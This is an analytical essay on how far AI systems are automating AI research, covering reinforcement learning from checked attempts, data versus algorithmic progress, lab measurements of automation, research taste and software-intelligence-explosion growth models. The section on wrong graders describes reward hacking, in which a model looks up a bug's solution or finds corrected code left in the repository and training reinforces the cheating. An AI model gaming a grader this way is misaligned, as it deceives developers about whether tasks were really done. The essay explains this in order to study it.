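The strongest evidence that models can learn to solve new problems from their own checked attempts comes from *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026). It tracked a fixed set of problems that the base model had failed in 256 attempts, and found that some became solvable during training. Luck may explain part of this result. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing it 256 times in a row, so the unchanged model would also solve some of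 these problems if retested.

A second experiment in the same study, which is harder to dismiss, grouped problems by how many of eight attempts succeeded and restricted training to one group at a time. Training on the group with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's level on both benchmarks, while training on easier groups could lower it. On this account, the narrowing that Yue and colleagues saw comes from training too much on problems the model can already solve, and a developer can avoid it by choosing harder problems.

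Longer training also seems to help, though unevenly. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that in an experiment called ProRL, longer training kept extending the range of solvable problems on some difficult coding tasks and some unfamiliar kinds of task, but the gains levelled off on others. The survey also notes that, in theory, standard training can't reach an answer to which the base model gives zero probability. In practice, a language model gives almost any string of text some tiny probability, so the limit that matters is how many attempts a developer can run before one succeeds.

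*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) shows why improving old skills can be enough to overcome that limit. The chance of completing a long chain of reasoning is the product of the chances of getting each step right. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes a 50-step problem about once in 70,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about once in 13. The trained model can therefore solve problems that the base model would practically never have solved, even though the base model already had each of the skills involved. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites experiments consistent with this, in which models learned to combine skills they already had, but describes it as unclear how far they can learn completely new ones.

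This greatly weakens the sharpening objection as an argument about forecasts. A forecast depends on models solving harder problems each year, whether or not each solution uses a new kind of reasoning. Models can keep improving if solving some problems makes slightly harder ones learnable. They need tasks of gradually rising difficulty, though, because without the intermediate steps their success rate on the harder tasks stays at zero. It is also unclear how far this process can take frontier models, since Yue and colleagues worked with small open models and, as Cunningham and colleagues note, scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished.

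### Whether the gains spread

Training on mathematics carries over to other work to some extent. The survey cites controlled experiments in which reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved or improved several non-mathematical abilities more reliably than imitation of worked answers did. In other studies it cites, reasoning learned from checkable tasks helped much less with general questions than with other checkable tasks, and some improvements on optimisation puzzles came from superficial shortcuts. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well as others. Nature Asia reports that even within computing, DeepSeek had not yet seen marked improvement on some software engineering tasks.

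If transfer is weak, developers have to train on each kind of work directly, and the difficulty depends on how much time and money each check takes. Suppose a developer trains on 10,000 tasks with 64 attempts at each, for a total of 640,000 checks. If a check takes one second of computing, 1,000 processors finish in under 11 minutes. If each check is a biology experiment that costs $1,000, the total is $640 million, and each round of training has to wait for cells to grow. Chan and colleagues expect progress in fields such as biology to rely more on slow, noisy or costly feedback from the real world. AI research is closer to mathematics, because an AI system can change a training program, run it and measure the result.

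Many tasks can't be checked with a unit test but don't require a laboratory experiment either. For these, developers can have another language model grade answers against a list of criteria. A comment in the forum discussion *Trust me bro just one more RL scale up* takes AI results at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a sign of what is possible on such tasks, because proofs in ordinary language have to be judged informally. But proofs have agreed standards of correctness, so these results may not carry over to tasks without them, such as writing a business plan.

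Cunningham and colleagues build this unevenness into their model of the feedback loop. They separate narrow capabilities, which help AI systems find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so research could accelerate while broad capabilities lag. Let S be the percentage by which the rate of algorithmic improvement rises when efficiency rises by 1%. Efficiency accelerates by itself if S is above 1, but broad capabilities accelerate only if

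S + σ > 1

where σ measures how the benefit to broad capabilities from further efficiency gains changes as efficiency rises. It is negative if that benefit shrinks.

If three successive doublings of efficiency take 12, 9 and 6.75 months and raise broad capabilities by 10, 7 and 5 points, S is about 1.4 and σ is about −0.5. Efficiency is accelerating, but growth in broad capabilities slows from 0.83 points a month to 0.78 and then 0.74.

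Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration in narrow capabilities is more likely in the near term. They suggest that AI systems could become better than people at optimising algorithms while a lack of data holds them back elsewhere. That gap could close quickly if a narrow system discovered a way for models to learn from very few examples, which would help in the fields where feedback is scarce.

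Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) summarises a November test of six models on real tasks from the organisation's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led its capabilities index. The test covers only one organisation's work and doesn't show whether better checks would fix the failures.

### Data progress or algorithmic progress

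Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data accounts for most of the measured gain in algorithmic efficiency. His main example compares two open models, Qwen3 and the older Llama 2. They have almost the same architecture and training setup, but Qwen3 performs far better, which he attributes to more data and, above all, to data chosen for the tasks that people measure. He compares the change to a child whose whole upbringing prepares them for one exam, so that they score much higher even though their natural ability may be the same.

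Millidge describes his case as informal, and the two models differ in too many ways to settle the matter. He proposed training old and new designs on old and new data with compute fixed. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* did much the same with small models and attributed most of the gain to data. It also found that the gains from data and design were mostly independent, so a developer could benefit from the newest data without the newest design. But it cautions that better designs mattered mainly because they made much larger training runs possible, a benefit that a test with small models can't measure.

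Cunningham and colleagues take from Ho and others the opposing view that new algorithms mostly help a model get more from the same data. If that is correct, research relieves a data shortage, but if Millidge is right, research depends on a continuing supply of better data.

Scale may also explain much of the gain. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the study by Gundlach and others that compared the Transformer with the LSTM, attributes most of the past decade's efficiency gains in initial training to innovations whose benefit depends on scale. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, thinks that both data and scale matter. His best guess of 10x a year would imply a millionfold gain over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and a gain that large is hard to attribute to changes in architecture. Better data more easily explains why models improved over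 the past year without much growth in training compute. But some studies tried to exclude synthetic data and distilled models and still found very fast progress, so data is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The distinction matters for a forecast because it changes what an automated researcher has to be good at. Millidge moved slightly towards longer timelines. He argues that having experts write examples and tasks for every human skill would be slow and expensive, and that needing so much of this work suggests models still lack a general ability to learn. According to Cunningham and colleagues, filtering web text seems to give a one-time boost, but developers may be able to keep producing data for later training, and AI systems could do much of that work. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a similar view from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, that many past improvements in text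 collections are the kind an automated researcher could find by testing different data.

### AI systems as builders of environments

A training environment is a simulated task with an automatic score, in which a model learns by trial and error. It might be a code repository with a bug to fix, or a copy of a travel website where the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing. Barber and Denain call the supply of good environments a key bottleneck, and report that demand is growing for office work such as filing expenses and updating customer records. Successful attempts can also serve as ordinary training text, so an environment is a source of synthetic data.

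| Item | Reported price or spending |
|---|---|
| One task | Mostly $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Environments at Anthropic, one year (discussed in 2025) | Over $1 billion |
| Research compute at OpenAI, 2026 (projected) | About $19 billion |

The prices come from Barber and Denain's interviews and the press reports they cite. The last two rows concern different companies, but they suggest that developers spend far less on environments than on compute. If environments are still a bottleneck, it is because more money doesn't easily buy more good ones. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that experts were fairly easy to find, but managing them and checking their work was hard.

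Mechanize, a company that builds environments, argues that cheap tasks cost more overall. Its *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts at a task, each 500,000 tokens long, at $15 per million tokens. That comes to $480, or $2,400 if the task is used five times. If half of all $200 tasks are too flawed to teach anything, each useful one costs $5,200 including compute, against $4,400 for a $2,000 task that always works. Mechanize has an interest in this conclusion, but the arithmetic supports it if cheap tasks do fail that often. Its founders also argued, in a 2025 essay that Cunningham and colleagues cite, that a lack of good data could hold back AI capabilities.

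Synthetic data and automated research overlap when AI systems write the tasks and graders used in training. If they could do this well, the supply would grow with computing power instead of with the number of contractors, and each model could help prepare the training of the next. Some of this already happens. DeepSeek's supplement includes prompts for generating test cases for code problems and for using an earlier model as a judge. In *Trust me bro just one more RL scale up*, a commenter expects that AI help with environments will probably have a substantial effect. The commenter also thinks developers are already automating the collection of software tools for models to practise on, but that this adds little value.

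Barber and Denain don't estimate what share of environments AI systems build. AI makes it easy to produce more environments, but their interviews suggest that making good ones is difficult. One laboratory researcher complained that people have AI write buggy copies of websites, which are useless for training. Another interviewee worried that contractors hired for their expertise were just using language models.

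### When the grader is wrong

Learning from checked attempts depends on a high score meaning that the model did the task. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score without doing the task. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. A model asked to fix a bug may look up the solution, or find the corrected code in a later version of the repository that the developer forgot to remove. Training then reinforces the cheating.

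Grading errors, even when rare, do the most damage on hard tasks, where forecasts of rapid progress depend most on the method working. Suppose a grader accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If a model is right half the time, 1,000 attempts produce 500 correct answers and 25 false passes, so about 5% of rewards go to wrong answers. If it is right 2% of the time, they produce 20 correct answers and 49 false passes, so 71% of rewards go to wrong answers. If the grader's errors follow a pattern, training makes the model produce more of the wrong answers that exploit it.

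People can find some of these faults by solving a task independently or reading successful attempts. Barber and Denain report that models have become less prone to reward hacking over the past year, but one founder said a grader still takes many rounds of correction. This limits how much of the work AI systems can take over, because a model that writes both the answers and the grader may make the same mistake in both. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that the less independent a reward is of the model being trained, the more the model's measured gains depend on exploitable faults in the evaluator.

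An AI system can partly check whether training in a new environment is useful by training a small model there and measuring its performance on separate tasks. The check is only as reliable as those tasks. For abilities such as judging which research question is worth months of work, a reliable test would itself take months.

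## How much AI research AI systems now do, and how much faster it goes

Claims about automated AI research usually rest on one of four quantities. The share of code that AI writes is the easiest to measure. The share of research tasks that AI completes without help is harder to measure, because someone has to decide what counts as help. Uplift is the factor by which AI tools raise the output of researchers or engineers. The speed of AI progress is how quickly models improve compared with how quickly they would improve if AI did none of the work. One of these quantities can be high while another is low. For example, AI can write nearly all of a company's code while the company's models improve only slightly faster than before.

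### Why a large share of the work can mean a small speed-up

Suppose a researcher's 40-hour week consists of 16 hours of coding and 24 hours of reading, planning, discussing results and waiting for experiments. An AI system takes over the coding and does it ten times faster, in 1.6 hours. The week's work now takes 25.6 hours, an uplift of 1.56x, even though AI writes all the code. If coding took no time at all, the uplift would still be only 1.67x.

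Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, a rule for partial speed-ups:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original working time that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. Making 40% of the work ten times faster gives 1.56x, and making 90% of it ten times faster gives 5.3x. The slow part soon takes over. In the example, it grows from 60% of the researcher's time to 94%.

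AI progress speeds up by less than the uplift, because researchers control only part of that progress. In the earlier example, effective compute grew 15x a year, with 3x from algorithmic efficiency and 5x from training compute. If researchers get 1.56 times as much done and algorithmic efficiency improves 1.56 times as fast, efficiency grows 5.6x a year and effective compute 28x. Capability rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so progress is 1.23 times as fast. The table repeats the calculation for other cases.

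| Share of work made ten times faster | Uplift | Speed of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 1.4x | 1.16x |
| 40% | 1.56x | 1.23x |
| 56% | 2x | 1.4x |
| 83% | 4x | 2.2x |
| 90% | 5.3x | 2.7x |

The estimates in the last column are generous because they assume all the extra output turns into better algorithms. Researchers may run short of chips for experiments or find the next improvement harder to discover.

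### Code and tasks at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure covers lines of production code that the company can attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that AI generated 75% of new code there, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to Tom's Hardware. Both companies' figures are self-reported, and engineers still directed or approved the work.

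Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain. By Amdahl's law, an engineer could finish 8 times as many projects only if AI sped up at least seven eighths of the original work. If coding was 40% of the job and became 8 times faster, the engineer would finish 1.54 times as many projects. Merging 8 times as much code would then mean that each project contained about five times as much code as before.

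Some of the extra code is useful work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But Anthropic would not have assigned anyone to spend four years on it, so counting the fixes as four years of saved labour exaggerates their value.

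At Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck as Claude produced more code, so the company now has Claude also review each change. In a retrospective test, this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

The most detailed figure for the share of tasks AI does is Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which the company introduced in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, where AI has no part in the work, to level 5, where AI works with full autonomy. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, a Business Standard article, that AI "collaborates" at level 3, doing large chunks of work under close human direction, and "leads" at level 4, completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August 2026,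 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks drawn from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages. The company sorted the tasks into 542 categories at different levels of detail, 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of any standard method.

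Even if every rating is right, the index is a poor guide to speed. About 64% of the work is at level 3, and the overall speedup depends mostly on how much faster that part goes. Suppose the shares represent working time, the work Claude leads goes ten times faster, and work below level 3 goes no faster. The overall speedup is then 1.5x if collaboration makes the level 3 work 1.2 times faster, and 3.5x if collaboration makes it 4 times faster.

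The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months may also exaggerate the change. A task moves from level 3 to level 4 when a person supervises the whole task instead of directing each stage. If a model needed directions four times during a task in February and once in August, the task could move up a level even though the person saved only a few minutes.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced person several days. People still choose the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

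By mid-August, agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and one in ten used more than $7,000. These figures measure how much AI the staff use rather than how much it achieves, since six hours spent on a failed attempt add as much running time as six hours spent on a successful one.

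OpenAI's data on results are more informative. Between January and July, agents succeeded more often at tasks of several levels of difficulty, as judged by another AI system. But people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. Researchers who ran experiments were running more of them than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although the company's computing power had also grown a lot.

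OpenAI researchers now post fewer requests for help in one of the company's main technical support channels, and a team that used to hold regular sessions to fix colleagues' experiments has stopped holding them. OpenAI found no sign that the requests had moved to another channel staffed by people. This small observation is harder to explain by extra computing power. Agents seem to have removed a source of delay, though not necessarily the most important one.

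### How much more researchers get done

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then a new model, than they would have with no AI. The median answer was about 4x. This figure is also reported in the model's system card, which describes its tests and risks. The question covered projects the staff would have worked on anyway and excluded tasks that became worthwhile only because AI made them easier. Anthropic found the result plausible but expected the true increase to be somewhat lower.

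An uplift of 4x requires AI to speed up most of a person's work. If AI made the affected work ten times faster, that work must have taken up 83% of the person's time before. An engineer who spent nearly the whole week writing and debugging code might reach 4x, but someone who spent a third of the week on planning and meetings that AI didn't shorten could never exceed 3x.

In a review published in May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because well-calibrated answers are hard to get. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

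METR's doubts about calibration go back to a randomised trial it ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

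The slowdown itself is out of date because the developers used tools that predate today's agents, but the gap between their perceived and measured speed is still relevant. They thought they were working at 1.25 times their normal speed but were actually working at 0.84 times, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for an error of the same size would reduce Anthropic's 4x to 2.7x. Nobody knows whether the error is still that large, and people may judge a big speed-up more accurately than a small one.

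METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI. The confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less. METR considered these results unreliable because some developers would no longer take part if they had to work without AI, and others withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it. AI probably helped those people and tasks most, so the trial likely understated the gain.

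Surveys, despite their faults, are therefore the main evidence about current tools. Respondents to a survey that METR ran in May 2026 reported an uplift of 1.4x to 2x, well below the median at Anthropic. The two groups had different jobs and used different models, so both answers could be right. An uplift of 1.5x to 3x at the leading laboratories in mid-2026 would fit most of this evidence. By the earlier calculation, that range would make AI progress at most 1.2 to 1.8 times as fast.

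### Research projects that AI systems carried out

Case studies avoid the problem of self-assessment because other people can examine the result. Models do best when someone else has set a clear goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold gain as a speed-up of real training, since the result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is.

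The company has also tested agents on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. A method is scored by how much it closes the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. Claude-powered agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute.

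The agents proposed and ran every experiment, which goes well beyond speeding up code. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the winning method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic deploys. The agents also worked about ten times as many hours as the two people. Because each agent-hour cost less than $23, the extra hours are a fair advantage if the aim is to solve the problem, but they make the result a poor comparison of skill.

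Agents have done worse when they had no score to optimize. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol turned out much the same. Two projects are too few to give a failure rate, but they show that an agent can complete every practical step of a study and still produce something an expert would not accept.

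Having to satisfy an expert is a stricter test than some published successes in automated AI research have faced. Chan and colleagues cite an automated system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop attached to a major conference. Workshops usually have lower standards than the main programme. They also note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

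Everyday work falls between a test with a fixed score and an open research question. When a routine upgrade crashed tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix, which would normally have taken two to three days. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of its staff's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, although a Claude model judged the successes. Success is clear-cut in debugging, as in the speed test, so the contrast with the rejected papers fits the earlier evidence that models learn best where a program can check their answers.

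### From busier researchers to faster progress

The laboratories' reports mostly do not measure the speed of AI progress itself. Tom's Hardware pointed out that *When AI builds itself* does not estimate how much recent improvement came from AI's own contributions and how much from extra computing power, more data and human research. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the report a "bait and switch" because Anthropic had shown people coding faster with AI, not a system improving itself. His criticism is fair if self-improvement means full autonomy, which Anthropic plainly states it has not reached, but it does not settle how much AI is speeding up progress.

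OpenAI thinks overall progress will probably not keep pace with its figures for agent use and experiments, because the hardest tasks to automate will take up more and more of researchers' effort. On the whole, it considers the data consistent with its staff's impression that agents are meaningfully accelerating research.

METR tried to answer the question from inside a laboratory and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that November. Anthropic gave METR a high level of access but kept the right to remove anything non-public. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and disclose where they depended on the removed material, but outside readers have to take part of the assessment on trust. Even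 for those with access, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about how to combine it.

Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay on AI policy, gives a wide range of possible outcomes. It starts from Amodei's guess that efficiency grows 4x a year with human researchers. If there are plenty of easy improvements that people haven't had time to find, ten times as many researchers might raise this to 40x a year, though the essay describes that as unlikely. If people were already finding most of the practical improvements, automation might raise it only to 8x or 4.8x.

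With training compute also growing 5x a year, effective compute would grow 200x, 40x or 24x a year under these outcomes, instead of 20x. On a logarithmic scale, progress would be 1.8, 1.2 or 1.06 times as fast, so even a tenfold increase in each year's efficiency gain would less than double the overall pace. Progress would accelerate much more only if the gains fed back into research and kept growing. Cunningham and colleagues use reported uplift to estimate this feedback and find it still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration.

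Better data would narrow the range. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that companies track how researchers divide their time and how much research spending goes to capital, such as chips, instead of people. Recording how staff spend their time before and after they get a new tool would supply the value of p in Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies to publish the growth of their algorithmic efficiency and the share of technical advances that AI produces. Counting advances that make training cheaper would measure progress much more directly than counting lines of code.

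### Whether research taste will hold progress back

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run and interpreting their results. Anthropic and its critics largely agree that people are still better at it than AI systems. Anthropic says people have the advantage in choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. Hyperdimensional makes a similar point about devising interesting hypotheses and research agendas. Anthropic and its critics disagree about how much AI systems' weakness in research taste limits progress, and how long it will last.

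Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, argues in *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay for his site Interconnects, that the narrowness of automated research will keep progress closer to a straight line than to an exponential. He expects AI to automate most engineering and a good deal of routine research, including choosing settings for training runs. But in his view, an agent can test thousands of changes to lower one error score, while a leading model has to do well on many measures at once, and the best researchers get many ideas to work together. He attributes more than 90% of the difficulty of the training that follows a model's initial training on text to gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance without damaging other abilities.

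He also doubts that a company can make up for poor judgement with more agents. A researcher can usefully direct three or four, and some people can direct thirty or forty, but few could think of 300 worthwhile tasks a day. Agents that run on the same model also tend to produce the same ideas. If ten agents each have an independent 10% chance of finding an improvement, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, but if all ten try the same idea, the chance is still 10%.

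OpenAI's average of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday is consistent with this. But the heaviest users spend more than ten times as much on agents as the median researcher, so some people have found ways to direct many more agents. Lambert's last source of friction is organisational. Company leaders have to decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of chips, and he doesn't expect them to hand that decision to AI. Hyperdimensional agrees that such decisions, which involve negotiation and internal politics, look much harder to automate than coding.

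Anthropic answers that AI rarely advances through sudden insight. Ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart, and in between, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. On this view, even if Claude never develops good research taste, people could spend most of their time on the small fraction of work that sets the direction and leave the rest to Claude. Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to 20x if setting the direction originally took 5% of researchers' time, or to 4x if it took 25%.

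That calculation treats taste as a fixed number of hours, but poor taste also wastes the work that follows. Suppose one in five of a good researcher's ideas works and one in twenty of a model's, so the model needs four times as many experiments for each success. That hardly matters if an experiment costs $10, since the model can run them all overnight. If each is a $1 million training run, the model's average success costs $20 million and the researcher's costs $5 million. Taste is therefore most valuable where experiments are expensive, and Anthropic's argument works best for small improvements that are cheap to test.

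The most direct evidence that models are acquiring taste comes from Anthropic's own records of research sessions between January and March 2026. The company found 129 moments when a researcher took an unproductive detour. It showed models only the session up to the detour and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, with access to how the session ended, compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview, in April 2026, won 64%.

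Anthropic chose those moments because the researcher had done badly, so winning 64% of them doesn't show that a model is better than a researcher. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If those rates held generally, a model would make the better suggestion more than half the time only if the researcher went wrong at more than about two thirds of decisions, and a good researcher goes wrong less often than that. But the model could already be useful as a second opinion if the researcher can recognise which of its suggestions are better.

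The improvement from 51% to 64% in five months is still significant because both scores come from the same test on the same moments. Chan and colleagues also cite evidence that models are, in some situations, better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will succeed. This counts against treating taste as a fixed human advantage. It also weakens Lambert's comparison with AutoML, an earlier attempt to automate model design that never changed his job as a researcher. AutoML searched for good designs and settings within limits people had defined, whereas a language model can propose an experiment nobody had listed.

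But choosing the next step in a debugging session is a much smaller decision than choosing a question that deserves six months of work. A wrong debugging step wastes an hour and soon becomes obvious, whereas researchers may not notice that they chose the wrong question until the money is gone. The two rejected papers suggest that models were still weak at choosing research questions in mid-2026. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has empirical data on which tasks will remain difficult to automate or how strongly they will limit progress. A forecast that has AI doing nearly all AI research by 2028 assumes that judgement about months-long projects will improve about as quickly as coding has. The evidence so far covers only judgement about tasks that take minutes or hours.

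## When automated research outruns diminishing returns

Once AI systems do all AI research, progress speeds up only if the automated workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement. An economic model of innovation reduces this comparison to one number, r, which several researchers have tried to estimate from the history of AI and computing.

### The growth equation

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a Forethought report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the comparison with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling needs 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as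 the last, each takes three quarters as long as the last, and progress accelerates. If each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last, the pace stays constant.

Chan and colleagues use a more general equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is software quality, dA/dt is its rate of increase, and E is research effort, the amount of research work going on at one time. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers add when they work in parallel. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.5 if λ is 0.6, because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β and λ are both 1, the number of researchers has to double each time quality doubles to keep quality growing at the same percentage rate.

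Dividing both sides by A gives that percentage rate, A^(−β) × E^λ. Under full automation, AI systems supply all the effort. If effort is proportional to software quality, so that E = kA for some constant k, the equation becomes

growth rate = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is another constant. The growth rate rises as software improves only if λ is larger than β, which is the same as saying that r = λ/β is above 1.

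This ratio can also be measured before anyone automates research. When effort and quality both grow at steady rates, the equation holds only if λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of quality. So r is the growth rate of quality divided by the growth rate of effort, or the number of times quality doubles each time effort doubles.

The doubtful step is E = kA. It holds for methods that reduce the compute needed to run a model, because halving that compute lets the same chips run twice as many copies. But methods that make training more efficient give a developer a more capable model, not more copies. Chan and colleagues have to assume that this gain in capability is worth a proportional increase in the number of researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable. It matters because existing estimates of r for AI research are based on training efficiency.

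The assumption that research effort grows in proportion to A could be wrong in either direction. If effort instead grows as A^θ, progress accelerates only if r is above 1/θ. If doubling training efficiency makes the workforce 1.6 times as productive, θ is about 0.7 and r has to exceed roughly 1.4. If it makes the workforce four times as productive, θ is 2 and r only has to exceed 0.5. Chan and colleagues note that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius, which is a reason to expect a high θ.

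### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues' worked example uses values from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), in which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated λ and β for three subfields of AI research. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and the growth rate varies as A^0.39. Each doubling of quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

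Progress is ten times as fast after log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5 doublings, which Chan and colleagues round up to 9. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, an estimate of how fast software improvements alone now double training efficiency. The nine doublings then take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The equation predicts infinitely many more doublings in the following two months, so something it leaves out would have to slow progress before they end.

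With r at 0.7, the same calculation shows the feedback loop weakening. If λ stays at 1.40 and β rises to 2.0, each doubling takes about 1.5 times as long as the last. The first four take 4.5, 6.8, 10.3 and 15.7 months. After 37 months, software is 16 times as good as at the start, compared with about 300 times if it had kept doubling every 4.5 months.

The 17-month figure depends heavily on λ. A value of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with researchers duplicating each other's work. Ord treats 1 as the maximum. The estimate may be high because researchers had more and more computing power during the years the data cover, which made each of them look more productive.

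The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, and λ affects how quickly. The table varies only λ, keeping r at 1.39 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| λ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Doublings until progress is 10x as fast | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 76% | 8.5 | 17 months |
| 1.0 | 82% | 12 | 23 months |
| 0.6 | 89% | 20 | 37 months |
| 0.3 | 94% | 40 | 72 months |

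The last row uses the median value from Davidson and Houlden (2025), *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They get it by multiplying a λ of 0.6 by 0.5, because they attribute only half of software progress to researchers' thinking and the rest to compute for experiments. With that value, the same r leads to a tenfold acceleration after six years, and software has to improve about a trillionfold first. An r of 1.39 therefore doesn't by itself imply the 17-month figure.

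In another respect, the example is cautious, because it starts from today's pace even though the first fully automated workforce would probably be much larger than today's human one. If the first doubling took one month instead of 4.5, progress would reach ten times its starting speed in just under four months.

### How researchers estimate r

The usual method of estimating returns to research follows *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared how fast technologies improved with how fast research spending grew. That spending covers equipment as well as people. Researchers who want to know whether software can improve itself on a fixed stock of chips need the return to labour alone, which is lower.

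Forethought applies the method to algorithms in general. One survey of algorithms found a median efficiency gain of 28% a year on large problems. Programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4, though Forethought puts little weight on this rough calculation.

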